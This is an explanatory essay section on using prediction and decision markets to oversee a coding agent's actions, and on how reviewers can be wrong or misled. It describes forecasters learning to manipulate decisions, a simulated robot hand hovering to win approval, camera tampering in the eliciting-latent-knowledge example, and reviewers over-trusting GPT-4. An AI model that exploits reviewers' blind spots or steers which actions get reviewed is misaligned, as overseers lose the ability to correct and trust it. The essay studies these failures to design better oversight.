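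### Paying out on the jury's comparisons

The organisers could skip the traders and let the jury's comparisons set the funding. *The Pairwise Paradigm* (2025) presents a complete system that uses comparisons between pairs of options to divide shared funds. In the trial with 45 repositories, each repository appeared in about 31 comparisons, which was enough to fit a weight for every one. The organisers had to fit those weights anyway to settle the bets.

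In a case like this, the market is useful only if its prices are better than the fitted weights. *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals* suggests scoring competing sets of weights by how well they match jurors' comparisons, which would be a way to check. For a fair test, the organisers would hold back perhaps a fifth of the comparisons, fit weights to the rest, and see whether those weights or the market's prices better predict the ones held back.

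The objection is much weaker for dependencies. Even after Niemerg's AI system had removed the irrelevant ones, the 98 repositories had 5,314 links to dependencies, and jurors had made about 240 judgements on them. The objection doesn't apply to the coding agent, because 99.9 percent of its actions never get a verdict, so the verdicts they would have received have to be forecast. But a single trained model could also make those forecasts, so the company would still need to check that a market forecasts better.

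### Sixteen films and one reviewer

Kleros, which runs a blockchain-based service for settling disputes, tested such a market on the film tastes of its chief technology officer, Clément Lesaege, who also helped to design Deep Funding. In March 2026 it opened markets on the score Lesaege would give each of 16 films if he watched it. The score was a percentile, so 70 would mean that he liked the film more than 70 percent of those he had rated. He would watch only five of the films, and bets on the other 11 would make neither a profit nor a loss.

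Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026) reports that 113 people traded over about four weeks, many with $25 or $50 of free credit. The chatbot in the last column was ChatGPT on Lesaege's own account, which had stored his preferences and past ratings.

| Film | Why he watched it | His score | Market | His chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
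| *12 Angry Men* | Highest price | 27 | 71 | 30 |
| *Alien* | Second-highest price | 23 | 70 | 55 |
| *Bacurau* | Third-highest price | 30 | 67 | 55 |
| *Judge Dredd* | Random draw | 37 | 54 | 57 |
| *Demolition Man* | His own choice | 76 | 61 | 61 |

The market missed his score by 32 points on average, while his chatbot missed it by 19. ChatGPT without his history missed by about 42, and the average rating on Criticker, the site where he records his scores, missed by 38. Answering 50 for every film would have missed by only 22. Kleros takes the market's lead over Criticker as evidence that traders had learned something about his taste, but the market was closer on only three of the five films, and the two ranked the films equally badly.

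Kleros attributes the high prices partly to how Lesaege keeps his records. He is more likely to remember and rate films he enjoyed, so an average film ranks low among those he has rated. He also tends to watch films he expects to like.

Choosing films by price probably made the errors larger, because it favours films that the market overrates, just as an agent's search favours plans that the forecaster overrates. The market overrated the three films chosen this way by 37 to 47 points and the randomly drawn one by 17. One random film is weak evidence, but it is the only one of the five that fairly represents the market's accuracy on the films Lesaege didn't watch.

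The chatbot's lead is also uncertain because it rests on only five films, and Lesaege's own account had information that the traders lacked. Still, the lead suggests that a reviewer's past verdicts may be more useful than a crowd of forecasters. A company can give those verdicts to every model in its market, or just train one model on them.

### Markets that settle without a jury

All these markets need a human verdict from time to time. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that never does. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the verdict. If it is *r*, a forecaster that changed the forecast from *p*₀ to *p*₁ receives

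r ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead.

Scoring forecasts against the final one can reward honesty because the final forecaster has more information than the earlier ones. Suppose the current forecast is 0.5 and the next forecaster thinks the probability is 0.7. If later forecasters take its information into account and add their own, it should expect the final forecast to average 0.7. Reporting 0.7 then earns 0.08 on average, while reporting 0.9 loses 0.07 on average.

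But later forecasters see the report and may believe it. If reporting 0.9 raised the average last forecast to 0.9, the lie would earn 0.37. If enough other information arrived in between to keep that average at 0.72, the lie would lose 0.03. The last few forecasters are close enough to the end to influence the result this way, so Srinivasan and colleagues pay them a flat fee.

Honest forecasting is provably an equilibrium in these markets, meaning that no forecaster gains by lying if all the others are honest. The proof requires enough informed forecasters who reason perfectly, care only about average earnings and start from the same beliefs. Each must also have information whose errors are independent of the others' errors once the truth is known. Ordinary prediction markets need much the same assumptions for their guarantees, but they eventually pay out according to the actual outcome.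 In the jury markets, forecasters earn nothing if they all repeat the current forecast, which removes one easy way to cheat.

Independence is the hardest condition for AI forecasters to meet. Models trained on similar data are likely to make the same mistakes, and the market would pay them for agreeing, as peer prediction would. The flat fee also gives the last forecaster no reason to do any research, even though the other forecasters' pay depends on its answer. A coding company could use such a market to combine what its models know, but it would still need random reviews to find out whether the models are right.

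*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) settles bets using evidence that the traders submit. Its main example is a market on which of several language models is best at a task. Traders can bet, submit test questions with answers, or both. Once traders have submitted a set number of questions, the organisers calculate the share θ that each model answers correctly. They then draw the winner at random, with each model's probability proportional to e^(θ/τ), where τ is a constant they choose.

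The random draw limits what a trader can gain by hiding questions that its favoured model gets wrong. With 100 questions, two models scoring 70 and 60 percent, and τ = 0.1, the better model wins 73 percent of the time, and one more correct answer would raise this only to 75 percent. But the worse model still wins more than a quarter of the time. A smaller τ would make that rarer but would give each question more influence.

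Hossain and colleagues proved that a trader can gain at most a small amount by withholding evidence or misreporting its beliefs. The proof does not cover traders who invent evidence. Hossain and colleagues rely on a language model as judge to catch invented evidence, and traders can stake money to dispute its decisions.

Anyone can inspect the evidence, so the result depends on more than whether the forecasters agree. For the table deletion, a trader might submit the name of a program that still reads the table. That fact should decide the case no matter how many harmless programs the other traders list, so the company could not settle such a market by counting the pieces of evidence on each side.

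## When the forecast decides which action is taken

A coding agent often has several ways to do the same job. To free up storage, it could delete an old database table (action A) or compress the table and move it to cheaper disks (action B). The company can open a market on each action and have its software take the action with the higher forecast chance of approval. Hanson proposed this arrangement, called a decision market, in 1999, with refunds for bets on any action not taken.

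Suppose for now that the company reviews only the actions it carries out. Since the forecasts determine which actions those are, they also determine which forecasts the company will ever check, and a trader can exploit this.

### How lying can pay

Under the quadratic rule, a trader that moves a price from *p*₀ to *p*₁ receives the difference between the two scores. If the true chance of approval is *t*, the trader expects

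(p₀ − t)² − (p₁ − t)²

Suppose A's true chance of approval is 0.80 and its price is 0.78, while B's true chance is 0.60 and its price is 0.20. The last trader to arrive knows both true chances.

| Trader | Moves A to | Moves B to | Company takes | Trader expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.80 | 0.60 | A | 0.02² = 0.0004 |
| Dishonest | 0.50 | 0.60 | B | 0.40² = 0.16 |

The honest trader corrects a large error in B's price but earns nothing for it, because the company takes A and refunds the bets on B. The dishonest trader first pushes A's price down to 0.50, so the company takes B and refunds the false bet on A. The dishonest trader earns 400 times as much as the honest one, and the company ends up with an action that reviewers approve 60 percent of the time instead of 80.

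Refunds can also leave a trader with no reward for finding bad news. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one third. If the expert reports this, the company picks wind and the expert earns nothing for the discovery. If the expert reports the same belief about solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar and the expert expects to earn 2/9. A trader that finds a hidden fault in the coding agent's favoured plan has the same problem, because exposing the fault stops the plan and cancels the reward.

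A forecaster can also gain by misreporting when there is only one possible action, taken if the forecast passes a threshold. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) considers a lender who asks people in a community how likely a neighbour is to repay. The lender makes the loan if the forecast is above 0.6, and pays for accuracy only if the loan is made. Someone who believes the chance is 0.3 earns nothing by reporting 0.3, because no loan is made. Under the version of the quadratic rule in the paper's example, reporting just over 0.6 earns them about 0.40 on average. A forecaster could exploit the coding company's threshold of 0.95 in the same way if the company reviewed only the actions it allowed.

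### Choosing at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) showed in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a payment rule can make honest reporting the single best choice for every trader if and only if the company chooses its action at random and gives every action a nonzero chance, whatever the final prices are. This property is called full support.

To see why it is necessary, suppose the company will never take action B at the current prices, and two traders agree about everything except B. Nobody will observe what B would have led to, so both traders expect the same payment from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both because they disagree about B.

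To show that full support is also sufficient, Chen and colleagues divide the score by the probability of the action taken. As when the company divides payments by the review rate, the trader then expects the same total as if the company had tested every action. Suppose the company takes the higher-priced action 99 percent of the time and the other one 1 percent of the time. The two traders now expect:

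| Trader | From A | From B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.0004 | 0.16 | 0.1604 |
| Dishonest | 0.0004 − 0.09 = −0.0896 | 0.16 | 0.0704 |

Pushing A down to 0.50 still makes B the more likely choice, but the trader gains nothing from that and loses by misstating the forecast for A. The totals would be the same with any other split of probability between the two actions. The company doesn't have to announce the split beforehand. It can set the probabilities after seeing the final prices, as long as traders trust that every action will have some chance of being chosen.

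The proof covers traders who care only about their average payment from the current trade. A trader who can return later may still gain by misleading others and then correcting them. A trader with a stake in the decision, like the weather forecaster in Boutilier's example, may also lie.

### What random choice costs

The company must sometimes take an action that it believes is worse. This hardly matters with A and B, since taking B 1 percent of the time lowers the average approval rate by 0.2 percentage points. But the theorem requires every option to have some chance of being taken, even deleting the only backup of customer data if the agent could do that. At 100,000 decisions a day, a 1 percent rate means 1,000 actions a day that go against the forecasts.

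Lowering the chance of taking an action makes the payments larger when the company does take it. If the company takes B after giving it a 1 percent chance, it multiplies the score by 100. The trader that moved the forecast for B from 0.20 to 0.60 then receives 48 units if the reviewer approves and owes 32 if the reviewer rejects. At a chance of 0.01 percent, these amounts become 4,800 and 3,200. Chen and colleagues proved that if an action's chance can come arbitrarily close to zero, the company's possible loss has no limit.

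They also show how to choose the rate for a given budget. The minimum chance of taking an action is the largest payment it could require before scaling, divided by the budget. At $4 per unit of score, the company could owe at most $1.92 on B before scaling. If it can afford to lose $100 on the decision, it must take B at least 1.92 percent of the time. To lower that minimum to 0.01 percent, it would need a budget of $19,200.

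The company also has to keep its promise. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. The manager would have to be willing to hire the slower one now and then, which they call "simply not credible". Software can follow a random draw more reliably than a manager, but an engineer who sees that the draw has picked a dangerous command will want to stop it. If traders expect the engineer to step in, they have no reason to be honest about the command, because it no longer has a real chance of being run.

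Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated decision markets in which forecasters learned by trial and error to maximise their payments. Each forecaster had partial information about two urns, and a decision maker had to pick the better urn. When the decision maker chose at random with scaled payments, the forecasters quickly learned to report accurately, and the group learned as efficiently as a single learner with all the information. When the decision maker always took the urn with the better forecast, the forecasters learned to manipulate the choice, although the decisions were often still surprisingly good. The simulation is simple, but training on the payments was enough to produce the manipulation.

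### Trading tokens instead of scores

A trader that may owe 32 units needs good credit. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, avoid this by having traders buy tokens in advance. Each token pays $1 divided by the probability of the action, and only if the company takes that action and the stated result follows. If B has a 1 percent chance, a token on its approval pays $100. With a true approval rate of 0.60, the token is worth

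0.01 × 0.60 × $100 = $0.60

and a trader who can buy it for $0.20 should do so.

There are no refunds, so the trader loses the 20 cents whenever the company takes A. A false bet against an action is therefore no longer free when the company doesn't take that action. Wang and Pfeiffer proved that traders expect the same profit as under the scaled scores, but the payments are distributed differently. A trader usually loses the small price it paid, occasionally wins a lot, and can never lose more than it paid. The company still has to be able to pay $100 on every winning token.

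### Avoiding random actions

A company that needs only one adviser can do without randomness. It could pay the adviser a fixed bonus if the reviewer approves the action the adviser recommends, so the adviser does best by recommending the action most likely to be approved. Chen and colleagues (2014) show that payments can align a single adviser with a broad class of preferences, including a preference for the best average result. But with the fixed bonus, the company doesn't learn how likely approval is, and it is unclear how to extend the approach to several advisers who disagree.

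York and colleagues have several advisers report at once. No adviser knows what the others will report, so from each one's point of view, any decision might still happen. With suitable payments, this uncertainty replaces the random draw, and the lender can always choose the best borrowers according to the combined forecasts. The protection would be weaker with AI forecasters, because copies of the same model could probably predict each other's reports well enough to know which action the company will take.

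The decision maker can also score forecasts against her own evidence instead of the result of the action. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023), she has imperfect evidence about one of the actions, and the forecasters predict what it shows without seeing it. Their payments then do not depend on her decision, so she can always take the action that looks best.

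Suppose the coding company has a private test that good actions pass two thirds of the time and bad ones pass one third of the time. These are the accuracies in Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations. If an action has a chance *t* of being good, its chance of passing is

(2/3)t + (1/3)(1 − t) = (1 + t)/3

An action with *t* = 0.80 passes 60 percent of the time and one with *t* = 0.60 passes about 53 percent of the time, so the better action still gets the higher forecast. But all differences shrink to a third of their size, so payments under the quadratic rule shrink to a ninth. Correcting B's price would earn 0.018 instead of 0.16, and the company would have to pay nine times as much per unit of score to motivate the same research.

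Like the self-resolving markets of Srinivasan and colleagues, this works only if the errors in the evidence are independent of the forecasters' errors. A decision maker without evidence of her own could get it from one adviser in return for a share of the profits, or from two people through peer prediction. She would have to make sure that whoever provides the evidence doesn't collude with the forecasters.

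### Futarchy and the refund problem

*Futarchy* is Hanson's name for government by decision market. Voters would choose how to measure national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy if traders expected welfare to be higher with it than without it.

If bets on a policy are refunded when the government doesn't try it, a rich opponent can block the policy without losing money. The opponent bets that the policy will turn out badly, which pushes its price down, and the government rejects it. The opponent then gets the money back and can use it against the next proposal. Other traders can bid the price back up, and if they succeed and the policy works, they take the opponent's money. But they need enough capital to match the opponent's. If they fall short, their bets are refunded too, so they earn nothing for being right. The opponent can therefore keep making bad bets, whereas a trader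 who did so in an ordinary prediction market would run out of money.

Christiano suggested having investors stake money on policies instead of predictions. The government would pick each policy with a probability proportional to the money staked on it. The backers of the chosen policy would then pay the backers of the others an amount that depends on how far the result fell short of the best possible result.

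For example, if investors have put $900 behind policy A and $100 behind policy B, the government picks A 90 percent of the time. To reduce that to 10 percent, an opponent of A must raise the stake behind B to $8,100, and would lose some of that money whenever the government picked B and it went badly, so blocking a policy is no longer free. But the government still acts at random, and investing is risky even for someone who knows which policy is best, because the best available policy can fall short of the best possible result. Christiano suggested running decision markets alongside the stakes, solely to reduce this noise. He offered the idea as a sketch, based on an existing algorithm for repeated choices, and suspected a version of it could be proved optimal.

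### Why a conditional price may not measure an action's effect

Even if every trader is honest, the price on an action may be a bad guide to what the action would do. Suppose the coding company runs two markets on whether its systems will stay up for a week, one if engineers install an emergency patch and one if they don't. Hackers attack in 10 percent of weeks. In those weeks, the systems stay up 80 percent of the time with the patch and 60 percent without it. In other weeks, they stay up 99 percent of the time either way. Engineers install the patch in 90 percent of the weeks with attacks and 1 percent of the weeks without.

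If traders cannot see the attacks, the correct prices are about 0.82 with the patch and 0.99 without it. The price with the patch is lower because engineers install it mostly when the systems are already in danger. Software that chose the action with the higher price would not install the patch, even though it prevents many failures and never does harm.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by the blogger Anders_H, made this objection to futarchy in general terms. Hanson had discussed it for years as "decision selection bias". In *Decision Selection Bias*, he gives the example of a board that knows more than the traders about whether to dismiss its chief executive. The prices can favour keeping the executive even when the traders' combined information favours dismissal. Hanson chose the example as a worst case and thinks such reversals are rare. He recommends letting the market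 decide, or allowing the decision-makers to trade on what they know.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2025) argues that letting the market choose the action does not solve the problem. Suppose traders bet on two coins, and the organiser flips only the one with the higher price. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59 percent chance that it always lands heads and a 41 percent chance that it always lands tails. A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B if they expect someone to discover which way it always lands before the market closes. If the answer is tails, B's price will collapse, it won't be flipped, and they will get their money back.

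So8res, a commenter on the essay, replied that this reasoning fails for the trader who pushes B into first place, because that trader can't treat the high price as a sign that someone else knows something. By this argument, prices on actions that are unlikely to be taken may be far too high, but the action with the highest final price should still be the right one. Dynomight accepted that someone who knows they are placing the final bet should bid honestly, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last moment to bid.

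Bolton Bailey ran the coin market as a real experiment and revealed B's type 24 hours before the market closed. Hanson reports in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that traders bid B far above A before the announcement, as Dynomight had predicted. By the close, the prices reflected the coins' actual chances.

Dynomight then described a version in which the error can last until the end. Each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals B's type. Either is equally likely to happen first. If B stays ahead until one of them does, a bet on B counts in all the cases where the market closes first and in 59 percent of the others. It wins in 59 percent of all cases, so its fair price is

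0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 0.74

B therefore stays ahead of A at 0.60, and if the market closes first, the organiser flips the worse coin.

Hanson agrees that these prices are biased, but replies that the bias occurs only if new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. Organisers can avoid this by announcing the decision time shortly beforehand. If they don't know when they will decide, they can hold a market just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as a third option.

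*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that a market can also produce the bias without any outside information. Its main example is a giant bronze bull in Times Square that costs half a billion dollars. If traders believe that the market approves such waste only when the economy is strong, approval becomes a sign of a strong economy. Suppose welfare is 1 in good times and 0.5 in bad times, both equally likely, and the statue reduces it by 0.05. If the market approves the statue 60 percent of the time in good times and 40 percent in bad times, the expected levels of welfare are

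if approved: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.75

if rejected: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70

and the market favours the statue. The same reasoning can sink a useful bailout, because approving one suggests that a crisis is coming.

The essay also argues that making a few decisions at random won't help. If a coin flip settles 5 percent of decisions, the misleading part of the difference falls only from 0.10 to 0.095. More than half of all decisions would have to be random before the market rejected the statue.

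That calculation leaves out the division by the action's probability. With 5 percent of decisions random, the government builds the statue with probability 0.975 when market prices favour it and 0.025 when they favour not building it. Chen and colleagues' rule multiplies bets on approval by 40 when the government builds the statue against the market prices, which exactly makes up for how rarely that happens. The prices become 0.70 with the statue and 0.75 without it, so they favour not building it. A payment rule can therefore reward causal estimates that people then act on, contrary to the essay's conclusion, but it requires random actions and very large payments.

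Dynomight also gives an impossibility proof, which closely resembles the one for full support. It assumes that the organisers cancel all bets if the price ends below some level. Two traders who disagree only about what would happen in those cases will then bid the same amount. Dynomight accepts that randomising decisions can fix this flaw, but that doing so has a drawback.

Hanson hopes to make randomising less harmful by doing it only in the safer direction. He proposes randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the changes that the market would have accepted, since failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. This should give good estimates of what happens without the change, but estimates of what happens with it could still be biased.

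There is little evidence from real organisations. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* cites a study of markets at Ford, where employees bet on whether customers would like a new car feature if the company tested it. Prices in the low and middle range were far too optimistic. The essay suggests that traders took the decision to test a feature as a sign that it was good. The results are hard to interpret, though, because the researchers learned from Ford that some of these features never went to customers and that the company may have cancelled the bets on them.

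### Reviewing at random instead of acting at random

In all these examples, bets depend on what happens after someone acts, but a review doesn't have to. An engineer can read a proposal to delete a table, search for programs that still use it, and reach a verdict whether or not the agent ever deletes it. The company can therefore always take the action with the best forecast and randomize only which proposals it reviews.

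Suppose A and B each have the same chance *q* of being reviewed, whichever one the company takes. For each unit of score, the honest trader then expects *q* × 0.1604 and the dishonest one *q* × 0.0704. These are the payments from the decision market with random choice, multiplied by *q*, but the company never has to take B. The problem with emergency patches also disappears if the reviewer judges whether a patch was right for the situation instead of whether the systems later failed.

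Chen and colleagues compare their random decision maker to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If every question might be graded, and the assistant divides the grade by the chance of picking that question, students have no reason to neglect any of them. The comparison fits random reviews even better than random decisions, because the students have already written all their answers and grading a bad one does no harm.

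The company has to review some actions that the agent never carried out. If each of 100,000 daily decisions has two options, 100 reviews cover 0.05 percent of the proposals instead of 0.1 percent, and the payment per unit of score has to double to motivate the same research. Reviewing only the actions that the agent carried out would bring back the reward for lying, even though it would save money and only those actions can have done damage.

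Reviewing only the actions that the software allows would also harm a forecaster that is trained instead of paid. Suppose the forecaster wrongly gives 0.60 to a harmless kind of deletion. The software blocks every such deletion, so no reviewer sees one, and the forecaster gets no verdicts that would correct its error. If engineers train the forecaster by trial and error to maximise its total score, as in Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, it could also learn to steer decisions towards actions whose verdicts it can easily predict. The basic scheme avoids both problems because blocked proposals have the same chance of review as any others.

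Some questions can't be answered in advance. For example, no reviewer can observe whether a redesign reduces failures over the next six months if nobody builds it. The company then has to choose at random, find a proxy or accept forecasts that it cannot fully trust. It can sometimes try the rejected option on a copy of its systems, which makes the random action harmless. It could also restrict the random choices to options that reviewers consider safe, but traders would then have no reason to forecast the results of the excluded options honestly.

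The same problem can arise unnoticed in the basic scheme. A verdict may arrive days after the agent has acted, and by then the reviewer may know that the deletion broke the payroll system. If the software had blocked an identical proposal, the reviewer would see no damage and might approve it. The verdict, and therefore the forecaster's payment, would then depend on whether the agent had acted. To prevent this, the company should show reviewers only what was known when the agent made the proposal. Engineers can record the damage separately and use that record to check how often the reviewers' verdicts were right.

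## When the reviewer is mistaken or influenced

A reviewer who sees only the information available when a proposal is made can still reach the wrong verdict, and a perfect forecaster will predict that wrong verdict.

### A bad action with a clean review

Suppose the only program still using the table that the agent wants to delete is a tax program that runs every January. The program assembles the table's name from a year and a department code as it runs, so the full name doesn't appear in the company's code. Every reviewer searches the code for the name, finds nothing and approves.

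One forecaster has learned how reviewers treat such deletions and reports 0.98. Another has worked out that the tax program needs the table, so it reports a 0.05 chance that the deletion is safe. When the reviewer approves, the first forecaster scores 0.9996 under the quadratic rule and the second scores 0.0975. At $4,000 per unit of score, the second forecaster earns about $3,600 less for revealing the fault. The company comes to rely on the first forecaster, the software allows the deletion, and the tax program fails in January.

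If 1 percent of the agent's actions have faults that no reviewer would notice, the company will underestimate the share of bad actions by one percentage point, and more reviews of the same kind won't correct this. The forecaster's measured error will still be small.

Random mistakes do much less damage than systematic ones. Suppose reviewers overlook 10 percent of faulty deletions. If they do so at random, the best forecast of approval for any deletion that the forecaster recognises as faulty is 0.1, so the software blocks all of these and does better than the reviewers. But if reviewers always overlook one kind of fault and catch all others, the best forecast for that kind is 1, and the software allows every deletion with that fault.

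### What the model knows and what a reviewer would conclude

In the tax example, a model might know that the deletion is unsafe and still forecast approval. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report such knowledge. In their example, an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows it. The system must in some sense have represented the tampering to predict that video correctly.

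The obvious solution is to train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?", using cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two models that this training could produce. A "direct translator" puts what the system has worked out about the vault into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers when the person is right, so training on those cases favours neither. When the person is wrong, training favours the human simulator, because only it gives the person's answer.

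The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with two worlds that look identical on camera, though the diamond is safe in only one. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both. Likewise, a model that forecasts reviewers' verdicts has to give the same forecast for two deletions that the reviewers can't tell apart, even if it has information showing that only one is safe.

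Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into two theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their example is a model that learns from an engineer's judgements of whether code is correct. If the engineer makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, then every model that earns the most reward under all conditions simulates the engineer. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some on harder code, training may still produce a simulator, because both kinds of model earn the maximum reward during training.

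The second theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator. It covers training methods that treat all equally successful models alike, so it does not apply to methods that examine a model's internal workings or favour one kind of model for another reason. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the model divide the world into the same variables, which may make the problem look easier than it is.

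The coding company's basic scheme needs a human simulator, a model that predicts the reviewer's verdict. This becomes a problem when the company treats a forecast of approval as evidence that a deletion is safe. The company could also ask the model whether the deletion is actually safe, but if it can train the answer only on human verdicts, the model may learn to forecast the reviewer's verdict again.

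### Confirmation bias in oversight experiments

Reviewers' mistakes are likely to follow a pattern if reviewers tend to believe the AI system they are checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this tendency in *Confirmation Bias*, starting with transcripts from a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone. Bowman's team suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

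The transcripts point to a simpler explanation. On a broad exam-style test, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That strategy does better than the person or the model alone as long as each knows things the other doesn't, but it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows. People probably also send more messages about harder questions, so the figures don't show that cross-examination does harm. In a second task, with questions about a long story, the number of messages made no significant difference.

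Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment in which 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They could question GPT-3.5, which was right 75 percent of the time on its own. People who only talked to it were right 69 percent of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who first read its arguments for both answers were right 73 percent of the time, not significantly different from the model.

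In an extended version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong. But the probabilities these people gave had a larger mean squared error, 0.376 compared with 0.329. A company that used their verdicts would therefore catch more of the model's errors but get less reliable probabilities.

The main experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question they gave an initial probability, read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to investigate.

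The freelancers with suggestions were right 73 percent of the time and those without 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75 percent of the time, so accepting every answer without research would have worked about as well. Both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research than before, even when the answers were wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers.

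Many participants took their failure to find evidence against an answer as support for it. One who found nothing against a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". Experts judged that only 39 percent of GPT-4's suggestions on the 12 questions it got wrong would help a non-expert find the right answer.

The company's engineers know their subject and have five hours, so they should do better than these freelancers. But an engineer reviewing a table deletion could easily make the same error, because they approve it after searching for users of the table and finding none. The company also can't completely hide the agent's opinion, because proposing the deletion implies that the agent considers it safe.

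### Correcting for what reviewers believed

The company could learn even from a mistaken verdict if it knew what the reviewer had believed about the action. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera, and people who thought it had grasped the ball approved. A system trained on the approval alone learns to hover, but one that is also given information about what the people believed can infer that they like grasping.

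Lang and Forré assume that a person's score is a weighted sum of the features the person believes are present. Suppose reviewers give points for each terabyte of storage that a deletion frees and take points away for each program it breaks. They score two deletions:

| Storage freed | Programs broken | Programs the reviewer believes broken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 terabyte | 1 | 1 | −9 |

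Let *a* be the value of a terabyte and *b* the value of a broken program. If the company matches the scores to what actually happened, it gets

2a + b = 2 and a + b = −9

so *a* = 11 and *b* = −20. It would then conclude that any deletion freeing two terabytes is worth breaking a program. If it matches the scores to what the reviewers believed, it gets

2a = 2 and a + b = −9

so *a* = 1 and *b* = −10. A reviewer who had understood the first deletion would have given it −8.

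The second review is essential because *b* could take any value if no reviewer had ever noticed a broken program. Lang and Forré prove that the person's values can be recovered in full if the true features of each case are a weighted sum of the features the person believes are present across all the cases. The reviewers can therefore be wrong about many cases, as long as they sometimes recognise each kind of harm.

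The company would also have to know what each reviewer believed and how many programs each deletion really broke. Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to specify this exactly. They show that a less exact model of people's beliefs is enough if it can represent everything the exact one can, and they suggest building it from the internal representations of a large language model. Their work is theoretical, so nobody yet knows how well this would work on real reviews.

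The corrected score would also no longer forecast the verdict. If the first deletion were randomly chosen for review, the reviewer would give it a 2, and the company would count the corrected −8 as a large error. The company would need evidence other than ordinary verdicts to find out whether the corrections were improvements.

### How far more thorough reviews help

Rare reviews can be much more careful, as Gooen argued. The company's $50,000 a day would pay for 12 or 13 40-hour reviews instead of 100 five-hour ones.

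Extra time helps if reviewers use it to do something different. A 40-hour review might have time to run a full year's scheduled programs on a copy of the company's systems. That would reveal the tax program, whereas another 35 hours of searching for the table's name would not.

Panels help with slips that reviewers make independently. If each of three engineers has a 20 percent chance of missing a fault, a majority of them will miss it

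3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or about 10 percent of the time. If one objection is enough to reject the action, they will miss it only 0.8 percent of the time, though they will also reject more good actions. But if all three rely on the same search, they will all miss the tax program.

AI tools could look for faults that people overlook, but they can also narrow a reviewer's search. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment with 29 developers, some of whom started from a review written by ChatGPT. These developers kept 89 percent of the problems listed in that review and mostly looked at the parts of the code it mentioned. They did not find a larger number of serious problems than developers who worked without it. In a survey for *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), one respondent worried that reviewers would assume the tool had already reported every problem.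 Having engineers finish their own search before they see the tool's findings could limit this effect.

Engineers could use planted faults to test the reviewers as well as the forecaster. If reviewers approve 30 of 100 planted faults, the company learns how often they miss faults of that kind, and can train the forecaster on the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar strategy for the vault, in which a person secretly tampers with the camera and then labels the case. They object that a model could still match all these labels by simulating the most careful human possible. It would then fail on tampering that depends on facts no human knows.

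They then suppose that AI assistants honestly teach people as much as they can. Even then, they argue, a system might learn some facts through training far more cheaply than people could learn them with help, and the company would run out of money before its reviewers learned everything the system had. They are deliberately looking for the worst case, not making a prediction about coding agents. Most faults in today's software probably leave evidence that some affordable investigation would find. Thorough reviews work well for those faults, but less well for an agent whose plans rely on facts that no reviewer could learn in 40 hours.

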